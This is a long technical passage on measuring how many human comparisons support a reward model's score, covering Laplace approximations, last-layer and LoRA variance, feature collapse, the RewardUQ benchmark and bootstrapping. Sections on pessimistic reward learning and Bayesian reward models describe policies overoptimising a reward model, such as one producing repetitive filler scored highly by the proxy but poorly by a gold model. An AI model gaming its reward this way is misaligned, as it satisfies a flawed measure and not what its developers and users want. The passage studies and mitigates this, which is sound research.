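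Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that the comparisons cover as many differences from it as possible. They evaluate a policy by its average features over all prompts, so one reference vector is enough for all prompts. An effective sample size for a single response needs a reference answer to the same prompt, because otherwise the difference includes prompt features that same-prompt comparisons never tested.

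The starting model's answer is a natural reference for training, since the point of training is to improve on it. A single sampled answer could be odd, so the average embedding of several would be a steadier reference. In best-of-N sampling, the count for the top two candidates may be more relevant, since the reward model has to separate them. A human-written answer has been vouched for by someone, but it may be so unlike the policy's responses that they all get low counts.

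A reference that closely resembles the response causes a different problem, because the count is then high whether or not the response is good. A response that differs from its reference by a tenth of a unit of legal detail has a count of about 315, even though only four comparisons varied legal detail. This high count is correct, since such a small change can hardly affect the reward under a linear model. If the two embeddings are identical, the variance is zero and the count is infinite, but one of the texts might still contain a dangerous factual error that the embedding doesn't capture. Developers would do better to use the same reference for all responses to a prompt and to report the predicted reward difference beside each count.

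### The warning disappears as the reward rises

In the legal example, friendliness has a weight of 0 and legal detail has a weight of 1. A policy optimized for high reward will therefore add legal detail, the direction supported by only four comparisons. The table describes a response with $t$ more units of legal detail than its reference. The last column gives a different count, derived below.

| $t$ = predicted reward difference | Win probability | Standard error of the difference | Logistic count | Evenly matched comparisons |
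|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 9.0 | 37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 11.3 | 173 | 0.03 |

The logistic count starts at 4, falls to a minimum of 1.8 near $t = 2.4$, and then rises. Beyond about $t = 9.3$ it is above 100, so that much legal detail appears to have more support than a unit of friendliness. A developer who discarded every response with a count below 30 would reject modest amounts of legal detail but accept extreme amounts.

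The rise has the same cause as in the medical models, but Thomassen and colleagues' defence, that extreme predictions really are more certain, does not hold here. At $t = 10$ the predicted difference is 10 with a standard error of 11.3, so if the prediction is one standard error too high, the response is worse than its reference and its win probability is only about 22%. If the estimation error is normal, there is a 19% chance that legal detail lowers the reward, and this is the same at every $t$ because the prediction and its standard error both grow in proportion to $t$.

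The count of 173 comes from the delta method. The logistic curve is nearly flat at $t = 10$, so the method puts the standard error of the win probability at only 0.05 percentage points. But the error in the log-odds is so large that their true value could easily fall in the steep part of the curve, where the slope is thousands of times greater. The logistic formula can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude for a response far outside the data.

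### Counting evenly matched comparisons

An alternative is to work with the reward difference directly, without converting it to a probability. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies how much a single comparison reveals about the reward difference between its two responses. In the standard Bradley–Terry case, a label with win probability $q$ carries $q(1-q)$ units of Fisher information, which $H$ adds up. This reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the responses are evenly matched.

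Now suppose annotators make $n$ independent comparisons of one evenly matched pair. Together the labels carry $n/4$ units of information, so the estimated reward difference has a variance of about $4/n$. Setting this equal to the variance $v$ of the reward model's prediction gives

$$\frac{4}{n_{\text{even}}} = v \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n_{\text{even}} = \frac{4}{v}$$

This is the number of evenly matched comparisons. Xing does not define this count, and it seems to have no established name. The count equals the logistic count multiplied by $4p(1-p)$, so the two are equal for a 50:50 pair and the evenly matched count is lower for every other pair.

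In the legal example, the effective sample size falls from 3.1 at $t = 1$ to 0.03 at $t = 10$ and does not rise again. A value below 1 means that the data provide less information about the size of the reward difference than a single even comparison would. One such comparison is itself weak evidence, with a nominal standard error of 2 in the reward difference.

Two responses that were never compared with each other can also have data support if both were compared with a third. Suppose the model has no features and gives each response its own score. Annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, and all three score about equally. The estimated score difference across each of these links has a variance of 0.04, so the difference between A and C has a variance of 0.08 and a count of 50. A chain of ten such links would give a count of 10. If no chain connects two responses, the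 variance of their difference is unbounded and the count is zero.

### Certainty about the winner or about the size of the reward

The logistic count has two advantages. It follows the original definition, in which the imaginary cases are identical to the one being predicted, and it returns the true number of comparisons when all the evidence comes from one repeated pair. For example, if annotators compare two responses 100 times and one wins 95 times, the logistic count is 100, but the evenly matched count is 19, which many developers would find a strange description of 100 labels.

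The logistic count can also be high for good reason. If the legal example had 400 comparisons of legal detail instead of 4, with the same share of wins, the 95% interval for the reward difference at $t = 10$ would run from about 7.8 to 12.2. The more detailed response would then be almost sure to win, provided the linear model holds that far out. The logistic formula gives a count of 17,000, and a calculation without the delta method still gives about 2,400. The evenly matched count is only 3.1, which would alarm someone who only wanted to know which of the two responses to show a user.

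But policy training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. Zhao shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, overestimating a reward by 2.2, which is within the interval above, makes that response nine times as likely relative to the others as it should be. Optimisation also favours the responses with the most overestimated rewards, even when we are sure that every candidate beats the reference.

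The evenly matched count is therefore the better choice for limiting optimisation. It gives false alarms when the winner is obvious, but the logistic count can miss the cases that matter most. To cover the other question, a report could give the win probability with an interval, calculated by converting the ends of the interval for the reward difference. In the original legal example at $t = 10$, the interval for the win probability runs from almost 0% to almost 100%.

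Xing points out that annotators may split 50:50 because two responses are equally good or because they overlooked an important difference, and neither count distinguishes these cases. In the paper's model, an attention multiplier scales the reward difference that annotators perceive, and the information in a label falls with the square of that multiplier. At a fifth of normal attention, about 25 labels provide as much information as one label given at normal attention. The matrix $H$ still gives each of those labels the maximum weight of 0.25, so the count could be 25 times too high as a measure of evidence about the reward that careful annotators would recognise.

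### Priors as imaginary comparisons

Developers often add a ridge penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, to the total training loss to keep the weights small. In Bayesian terms this is a prior belief that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. Shen and colleagues show that such a prior adds $\lambda I$ to the information matrix, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The posterior variance, which combines the prior with the data, is then

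$$v_{\text{post}} = d^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

One evenly matched comparison between responses a unit apart adds 0.25 to the matrix in the direction they differ. Adding $\lambda$ therefore has the same effect as adding $4\lambda$ imaginary evenly matched comparisons in every direction. With $\lambda = 1$ and the fitted weights held fixed, the count for a unit of friendliness rises from 100 to 104, and the count for legal detail rises from 3.1 to 7.1. A third feature that no comparison varied, such as humour, gets a count of 4, which is more than the 3.1 that legal detail gets from real comparisons.

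The prior's own contribution to a difference $d$ is $4\lambda/\lVert d\rVert^2$, so a developer can subtract it:

$$n_{\text{data}} = \frac{4}{v_{\text{post}}} - \frac{4\lambda}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

The subtraction gives 100 for friendliness, 3.1 for legal detail and 0 for humour. It is exact only when the difference lies along a direction that is uncoupled from the others in $H$, as these three are. For one unit each of friendliness and legal detail, it gives 4.7, while the original matrix gives 3.0. For one unit each of friendliness and humour, it gives 1.9, although the comparisons alone cannot estimate that difference. In such mixed cases, the subtraction measures how far the data improved on the prior, so plentiful evidence about friendliness partly masks the lack of evidence about humour.

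Leaving the prior out of the variance calculation is cleaner when $H$ has an inverse, but $H$ may not have one if the embedding has thousands of numbers and the set of comparisons is modest. In that case, the developer can report the posterior variance as a share of the prior variance, $\lVert d\rVert^2/\lambda$. A share near 100% means the comparisons contributed almost nothing. The share is 100% for humour, 56% for legal detail and 4% for friendliness.

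The ridge penalty is also a reason to compute the count from posterior variance, which stays large where there are no data, rather than from sampling variance. If a developer refits the penalised model to fresh labels, the humour weight comes out as zero every time, because only the penalty affects it. Its sampling variance is zero, so its apparent count is infinite. For legal detail, the sampling variance with $\lambda = 1$ gives a count of 16 instead of 3.1.

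### A theory of pessimistic reward learning

Zhu and colleagues worked out what a policy should do with this kind of uncertainty. They assume fixed features and a true reward that is linear in them, and they use the average of the difference matrices without the weights:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

Their method first fits the weights $\hat w$ by maximum likelihood. It then draws a region around $\hat w$ that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and wide in the others. Finally, it evaluates each policy using whichever weights in the region are worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the best worst case. With $\bar d_\pi$ for the difference between the policy's average features and the reference vector, the worst case has a simple form:

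$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w^\top \bar d_\pi \;-\; f\,\sqrt{\bar d_\pi^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\bar d_\pi}$$

The first term is the predicted reward relative to the reference, and the second is a penalty for limited data, where $f$ is the radius of the region. If every comparison were evenly matched and $\lambda$ were zero, $H$ would equal $n\Sigma/4$, and the quantity under the square root would be $n/n_{\text{even}}$, where $n_{\text{even}}$ is the number of evenly matched comparisons. Since $f$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{even}}}$. A difference supported by 4 comparisons would then get ten times the penalty of one supported by 400.

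Changing the reference vector changes the penalties and so can change the pessimistic choice, but it does not affect which policy has the highest predicted reward. A policy whose average features match the reference has zero penalty.

The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about twice the penalty on the best policy. The comparisons therefore need to cover the difference between good behaviour and the reference, but need not cover much bad behaviour. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the chosen policy should earn a true reward close to or above that of any policy the data cover well.

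Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring uncertainty can fail however many comparisons there are. Their example has four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare B with C once and A with B in the other $n-1$ comparisons. Although C is better than B, B wins their comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, the fitted model gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that maximises the predicted reward will often choose A or B, losing at least 1 unit of reward compared with D. The average loss stays above 0.1 for any $n$ because the extra comparisons never involve the first feature.

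The problem shows up in the evenly matched counts, which are at most 1 for A and B because both depend on the first feature when measured against C. With 501 comparisons, D's count is about 499, because D differs from C only in the second feature, which every comparison of A with B tested. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic method's loss shrank towards zero while the ordinary method kept choosing badly.

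D has the highest count even though nobody ever compared it with anything. All its support comes from the assumption that the second feature is worth the same amount with or without the first, and the count would still be 499 if that assumption were false.

The theory's constants are too cautious to use directly. The radius $f$ depends on a lower limit $\gamma$ on the weight $p(1-p)$ of any comparison. If rewards can range from −3 to 3, differences can reach 6 and $\gamma$ is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the weight of an even comparison. The proof uses this full range of differences, though the theorem as printed uses half of it. With the full range, the sampling part of the penalty is a hundred times what it would be if all comparisons were even, so a practical count should use the actual weights in $H$ instead of $\gamma$.

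The guarantee also concerns a policy's average features over all prompts. Suppose half of a policy's responses have far too much legal detail and the other half far too little. The average difference from the reference could be zero, and so could the penalty. A zero penalty is correct for average reward under a linear model, because the errors cancel, but computing an effective sample size for each response would show that many have almost no support.

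Fixed features are the most restrictive assumption, since developers normally train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards by replacing each feature difference with the gradient of the reward difference, which measures how the reward difference responds to small changes in the network's weights. The extended bound has a term for the reward function's curvature that does not shrink with more comparisons, and they leave open how to remove it.

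## Estimating the variance of a neural reward model from its curvature

When the comparisons train the whole network, as they usually do, the linear formula $v = d^\top H^{-1}d$ leaves out part of the uncertainty. It treats $d$ as fixed, but another batch of labels would change the embeddings, and therefore $d$, as well as the last-layer weights.

A neural reward model has too many weights to build the information matrix $H$ for all of them. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and learns from 80,000 comparisons. Its information matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The matrix would also have no inverse, because each comparison provides information about only one direction in weight space, so 80,000 comparisons can cover at most 80,000 of the 8 billion directions.

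### The tangent at the trained weights

The usual way forward is to pretend that the network is linear in its weights close to where training ended. Write $\theta$ for all the weights and $\hat\theta$ for their trained values. Then

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) + \nabla_\theta r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

As in the nonlinear extension by Zhu and colleagues, the gradient $\nabla_\theta r$ takes over the role of the embedding, and the difference between two responses' gradients, $g$, takes over the role of $d$:

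$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^\top, \qquad v = g^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g, \qquad n_{\text{even}} = \frac{4}{v}$$

For the last layer's weights the gradient of the reward is simply the embedding, so the linear reward model is a special case.

The Laplace approximation gives the same formula, starting from the posterior distribution over the weights. Training with a ridge penalty finds the peak of that distribution. Fitting a parabola to the logarithm of the posterior at its peak gives a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature. If the peak is sharp, few other weights explain the comparisons nearly as well. The calculation happens after training, so it works on an existing reward model.

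The exact curvature also contains a term for how the gradients change with the weights. This term can be negative in some directions, and Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) note in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* that methods which keep it need ad hoc fixes. Under the linear approximation, the gradients don't change with the weights, so the term vanishes and leaves the $H$ above, known as the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix.

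The estimate depends on how well the tangent approximates the network. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, point to earlier experiments in which gradients changed a lot at the start of training and then settled, after which the network behaved much like a linear model. Reading $v$ as sampling variance also requires assuming that training on a different sample would end near the same tangent. This assumption seems plausible for a reward model that makes one pass over its comparisons.

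Nodet and George also adapt a "sandwich" estimator from classical regression, which uses the errors the model actually made instead of the noise it predicts. For comparisons the equivalent would be

$$v_{\text{sandwich}} = g^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i e_i^2\, g_i g_i^\top\Big)(H+\lambda I)^{-1} g$$

where $e_i$ is the gap between label $i$ and its fitted probability. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, $e_i^2$ averages $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the middle matrix is close to $H$. A much larger sandwich variance would reveal labels that are noisier than the model predicts. Like any sampling variance under a ridge penalty, though, it falls to zero where there are no data, so it can't replace the posterior variance.

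### A network with three weights

The effective sample size can change greatly depending on which weights we treat as uncertain. In a made-up example, a network's embedding is a single number, $\phi = a_1 \times$ real citations $+\ a_2 \times$ invented citations, and its reward is $w\phi$. All three weights are 1, so the network scores an invented citation as highly as a real one. Annotators judged 100 pairs that differed by one real citation and preferred the one with the extra citation 73% of the time. No annotator saw an invented citation. The prior has $\lambda = 1$ and is centred on the trained weights.

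| Weights treated as uncertain | Count for one more real citation | Count for one more invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only ($w$) | 83 | 83 |
| All three | 81 | 2.6 |
| All three, ignoring links between layers | 41 | 3.8 |

The prior supplies 4 of the comparisons in the first row and 2 in the second. The last-layer calculation gives both responses a count of 83 because they have the same embedding. When all three weights are uncertain, the invented citation depends on $a_2$, which no comparison tested, so it loses nearly all of its support.

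In any network, calculating the variance from the last layer alone can raise the effective sample size but never lower it, compared with using all the weights with the same prior and fitted probabilities. This is because treating the other weights as fixed means conditioning on their trained values, and conditioning a normal distribution never increases a variance.

The example also shows why people who use the Laplace approximation keep the tangent when they make predictions. If they instead drew weights from the normal distribution and ran the real network with them, the count for the real citation would fall from 81 to about 7. The comparisons determine the product $wa_1$ well, but many pairs of $w$ and $a_1$ have the same product. Those pairs lie along a curve, while the normal distribution spreads along a straight line, so it includes many pairs that fit the data badly.

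### Only the last layer

Estimating variance from the last layer alone takes little memory. An embedding of 4,096 numbers gives a curvature matrix with 16.8 million entries, which takes 67 megabytes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses an even smaller head, with about 512 weights, on a frozen language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the approximation in terms of feature differences, which is the form needed to calculate an effective sample size.

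This variance is complete if the language model was frozen while the comparisons trained the head, because the embeddings would have been the same with any other labels. If the comparisons trained the whole network, the variance leaves out how the embeddings depend on the labels, so the effective sample size is too high. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that leaving the earlier layers out of the variance estimate matters a good deal. Their correction predicts the earlier layers' gradients from the embedding by linear regression, then uses the result to loosen the prior on the last layer. They prove that the corrected variance is never smaller than the ordinary one. They tested the correction on a decision problem with a rare, high-reward action, which an agent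 with too little uncertainty can miss because it stops exploring too early. On the hardest version, the correction reduced regret, the reward lost through poor choices, from 55.8 to 21.8. In a separate test with a model trained on red wines, it raised the chance that a random white wine got a higher variance than a random red one from 88% to 96%.

The correction changes only the prior, so it makes a large difference where data are scarce and almost none where they are plentiful. It still uses only the embedding. In the three-weight example, it would lower the count for the real and invented citations by the same amount.

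Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their theory, the last layer does worse than the full network only when the number of data points far exceeds the network's width. This is often the case for reward models, but in the paper's experiments the gap disappeared once the network was trained. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and checked whether its wrong answers had higher variance than its right ones. The last layer scored 0.823 and the full network 0.842, where 0.5 is chance, and the difference was within the variation between runs. The last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the full network.

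Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. The film-review test depends only on the order of the variances, so a method that made every count ten times too high would score just as well. In the noise-free version of the model that Wilson and colleagues use, the prior multiplies every variance by the same factor, so the choice of prior sets the overall level. The last layer may well be good enough for ranking responses by support, although neither group tested a reward model. The level matters when telling a developer whether a score rests on three comparisons or thirty, and these tests provide little reassurance about it. But the disagreement isn't just about levels, because the wine test also depends only on order and the last layer did worse there.

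### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by training relatively few weights. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trained correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, adapters of rank 8 have 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Treating the adapter weights as uncertain accounts for changes inside the network that a last-layer calculation misses.

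Even so, the curvature matrix for that one layer's adapters has 4.3 billion entries. Laplace-LoRA, the standard method, approximates it with a Kronecker factorisation, which combines two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even these factors take a lot of memory, so Laplace-LoRA compresses them further. Each new response also needs a backward pass to compute its gradient, whereas an ordinary reward needs only a forward pass. This adds a lot of computation when a policy generates millions of responses.

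The factorisation usually ignores links between layers, which can make the count too high or too low. In the three-weight example, ignoring them halved the count for the real citation and raised the count for the invented one. The method also leaves out the pretrained weights. This is correct if the comparisons trained only the adapters and the head, since the pretrained weights would be the same whatever the annotators chose. If the comparisons trained all the weights, the count will usually be too high, though the strict inequality no longer applies, because a prior on $A$ and $B$ differs from a prior on the full matrix.

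Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, were the first to try Laplace-LoRA on a language reward model. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences acted as the gold model and labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A reward model with only 70 million parameters learned from those labels. Yang and colleagues then sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which allows best-of-N sampling up to a KL divergence of about 8.4, and selected responses by a penalised reward:

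$$\tilde r = r - k\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = r - k\sqrt{v}$$

Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall at large N. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation considerably and performed about equally well, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at lower KL divergence. The penalty also grew with N, as one would expect if harder selection picks responses further from the training data. Averaging several reward models beat a single unpenalised one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each helped further. The paper presents these results as curves, so the gain is hard to quantify.

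In one of their examples, reinforcement learning overoptimised a policy against a small reward model. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the policy produced a long string of phrases like "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

This is encouraging evidence that curvature variance is higher for the responses that deserve less trust, but it doesn't show that $4/v$ would be the right number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for $k$, and if every variance were ten times too small, a $k$ ten times larger would select exactly the same responses under the variance penalty. They also computed the variance of each response's reward on its own, whereas calculating a count requires the variance of the difference between that reward and a reference response's reward.

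### Every weight

Including every weight removes the bias from holding some fixed. The difficulty is the size of $H$, and there are two main ways to handle it.

One is to rewrite the formula in terms of similarities between comparisons. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are by the dot product of their gradients. Let $K$ hold the similarity $g_i^\top g_j$ for every two training comparisons, and let $\mathbf{k}$ hold the similarities between a new pair of responses and each training comparison. Then

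$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[g^\top g - \mathbf{k}^\top\big(K + \lambda V^{-1}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}\Big]$$

where $V$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$. The calculation starts with the prior variance, $g^\top g/\lambda$, and subtracts whatever similar comparisons explain. If the new pair has zero similarity to every comparison, the variance stays at its prior value. This gives "similar cases" a concrete meaning for a neural network: two cases are similar if the same small changes to the weights would move both predictions.

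With 80,000 comparisons, $K$ has 6.4 billion entries, which is manageable. But computing them requires a gradient of 8 billion numbers for each comparison, and storing these gradients at two bytes per number would take 1.3 petabytes.

The other way is to keep only the directions about which the comparisons provide the most information. The Lanczos algorithm finds these by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$, without storing $H$. A hundred of these directions still take about 3 terabytes for an 8-billion-weight model. Miani and colleagues shrink them by sketching, a random compression that preserves lengths to within a small error $\varepsilon$ with high probability. The memory needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

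Dropping the remaining directions biases the count downwards, because the calculation treats them as having no data. Miani and colleagues cite evidence that the information falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so a few directions capture most of the total. But a topic covered by only three comparisons lies in one of the weak directions, so a truncated calculation may give it the same count as a topic that no annotator saw. The score that Miani and colleagues use is even coarser, because it sets the variance to zero in every direction it keeps. It can flag unfamiliar inputs, but it can't distinguish a topic with five comparisons from one with five thousand.

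Sketching also makes high counts less accurate. Suppose the kept directions account for all but 1% of a gradient's squared length. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the sketched estimate of the remainder could be anywhere from zero to 11%, and the variance would be wrong by a similar factor.

Some shortcuts avoid this computation but don't measure how much data supports a score. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) assumes that all weights are equally uncertain, so its variance estimate depends only on the length of the gradient. The method doesn't use the training data, so it suits language models whose data are secret but can't count the comparisons behind a score.

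*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions, taken from the path the weights follow early in training. On simulated control tasks, with small networks and 60 comparisons, this method matched or beat ensembles and the Laplace approximation at predicting preferences, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. However, an effective sample size computed this way would have the same bias as one computed from the last layer alone, because the method treats every direction outside the 200 as certain. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model.

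### Different responses with the same embedding

The invented citation is a case of feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this as a network giving an unfamiliar input the features of familiar ones, so that distance and density in feature space no longer reveal that the input is unusual. Reward models seem especially prone to it because they are trained only to predict which response annotators prefer, and this training does little to preserve distinctions that never affected a label. If no annotator ever saw an invented citation, the comparisons don't train the model to represent whether a citation is real.

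The last-layer count is infinite for any response with the same embedding as its reference, which collapse can cause. In this example, that would happen if $a_2$ were 0 instead of 1, because adding an invented citation would then leave the embedding unchanged. If all the weights were treated as uncertain, the count would be 4, all of it from the prior.

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by training distance-aware networks, which have to keep different inputs apart. The constraint is

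$$L_1\, \mathrm{dist}(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, \mathrm{dist}(x,x')$$

The lower limit stops the network from giving different inputs the same features, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The best-known method, SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), enforces both by restricting how much each layer can stretch its input. If a layer adds a correction to its input, and the correction always changes by less than the input does, two different inputs can never have the same output.

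The guarantee is weaker in practice. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that image networks that reduce resolution can't satisfy the constraint, and notes that most users set the limit too loosely for the guarantee to hold because looser limits work better. A reward model has a similar problem, since it compresses a response of perhaps a thousand words into one embedding. The measured benefits are also mixed. When Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained networks on one set of photographs and tested whether their uncertainty could pick out photographs from a similar set, SNGP scored 0.52, barely above chance, while an ordinary last layer scored 0.62.

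For text, it isn't even clear which distance to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that a suitable distance is hard to choose for complex data, and the usual method preserves geometric distance between inputs. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning, while a good paraphrase may share few words with the original. A reward model should treat paraphrases alike so that comparisons about one response can support another. Collapse is harmful only when it hides a difference people care about, and no distance between texts can identify these cases without already containing much of what the reward model is supposed to learn.

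Using all the weights offers partial protection, because gradients in the early layers depend on the actual words, so two responses can have the same embedding but different gradients. But this sensitivity to wording will tend to lower the counts of harmless paraphrases. A practical check would be to write pairs of responses that differ in one important respect, such as whether a citation exists, and see whether the count changes.

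### The *RewardUQ* benchmark

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models so far. It tests four:

- a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Laplace approximation on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of 20 small networks, all using the same frozen embedding
- an ensemble of eight sets of LoRA adapters
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the embedding 20 times and measures how much the reward implied by a fine-tuned policy varies.

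The reward models started from either Qwen3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. In the benchmark, each method was trained on three datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of preference questions. The adapter ensemble and dropout required too much compute to run on models above 4 billion parameters.

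A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses' rewards don't overlap. The benchmark then ranks methods by

$$RS_{0.2} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are how many of each were confident. If a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 60 of them confidently, and is confident about 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57.

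The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with frozen embeddings did much better starting from Skywork than from plain Qwen3, where they did worse than the two that adjust the network. This fits the argument about feature collapse, since a frozen embedding can support good counts only if it already represents what people care about. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the benchmark paper attributes to overconfidence.

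Calibration was reasonable. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The error of the interval limits was below 1 point, though it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters. But this error only counts limits that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency. An interval from 0% to 100% would have no error, so a low error doesn't show that the variances are the right size.

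The benchmark's Bayesian linear head also drops the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ from $H$ so that the matrix takes less computation to update when new comparisons arrive. This would distort a count. An evenly matched comparison should have a weight of 0.25 but gets 1, so $4/v$ would be four times too high. A comparison with a win probability of 95% should have a weight of 0.0475, so its contribution would be 21 times too high. Using $1/v$ instead would fix the count for evenly matched comparisons but not for lopsided ones. The count would be most inflated where annotators nearly always agreed, such as between a harmless answer and a dangerous one.

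As printed, the formulas also apply the prior inconsistently. They fit the head by minimising the *average* loss plus a ridge penalty, but add the same $\lambda$ to an $H$ that *sums* over comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty used in fitting is equivalent to 620 on the summed scale. For a unit difference that no comparison covers, $\lambda = 0.01$ gives a count of 0.04, while 620 gives 2,480. The benchmark can tolerate such choices because it adjusts its settings to get good rankings and calibration. For example, to form intervals it multiplies the standard error by 0.5 for the linear head and by 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout. A count has no such adjustment, so a developer would have to restore the weights and use one prior throughout.

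*RewardUQ* deliberately did not test whether any of its methods improves a policy, to keep the evaluation of the uncertainty estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. It also did not compare the variances with the quantity they approximate, which is how much a reward difference would change if the developer retrained the model on fresh comparisons. Measuring that directly requires training more than one reward model.

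## Estimating the variance by retraining: the bootstrap and ensembles

Curvature methods predict how much a reward difference would change under another batch of labels. A developer can also measure this by retraining the model many times on slightly different data. Retraining needs no tangent or information matrix, and it includes every weight that training can change. Its drawbacks are that it takes many training runs and, less obviously, that the retrained models often give similar rewards to inputs unlike any in their training data.

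Fresh labels are expensive, so the usual approach is the bootstrap, which makes new datasets from the original one. The ordinary bootstrap draws cases at random with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The parametric bootstrap keeps every case and simulates a new outcome for it from the fitted model. If the model gives a patient a 20% risk of dying, that patient dies in about 20% of the simulated datasets.

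### Counts for any model that predicts a probability

The original definition of effective sample size divides the variance of one outcome by the variance of the prediction. In their 2025 paper, Thomassen and colleagues point out that this ratio makes sense for any model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The variance of the outcome is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ whatever the model, and $B$ bootstrap refits supply the variance of the prediction:

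$$\hat n_* = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat p_b - \bar p)^2}$$

Here $\hat p_b$ is the prediction of refit $b$ and $\bar p$ is the average over the refits. Thomassen and colleagues suggest refitting the model about 200 times during development and distributing stripped-down copies of the refits with it. A hospital can then compute every copy's prediction for a new patient without the training data.

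As in their test of the logistic formula, they simulated outcomes from a fitted model so that the true counts were known. This time they simulated 100 sets of outcomes for 2,812 of the GUSTO heart-attack patients and ran 200 bootstrap refits on each set.

They repeated this for five kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network, an elastic net (logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients), XGBoost (many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it), and a random forest (an average of many decision trees grown on resampled data). The ordinary bootstrap did well for the elastic net and, in a larger test, for logistic regression. It gave counts that were somewhat too high for XGBoost, far too high for the random forest, and too low for the neural network. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all five.

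The missing 37% of cases may explain the low counts for neural networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) warns that the ordinary bootstrap can hurt neural networks because each network trains on only 63% of the distinct cases. Networks trained on fewer distinct cases will tend to vary more than networks trained on a full fresh sample.

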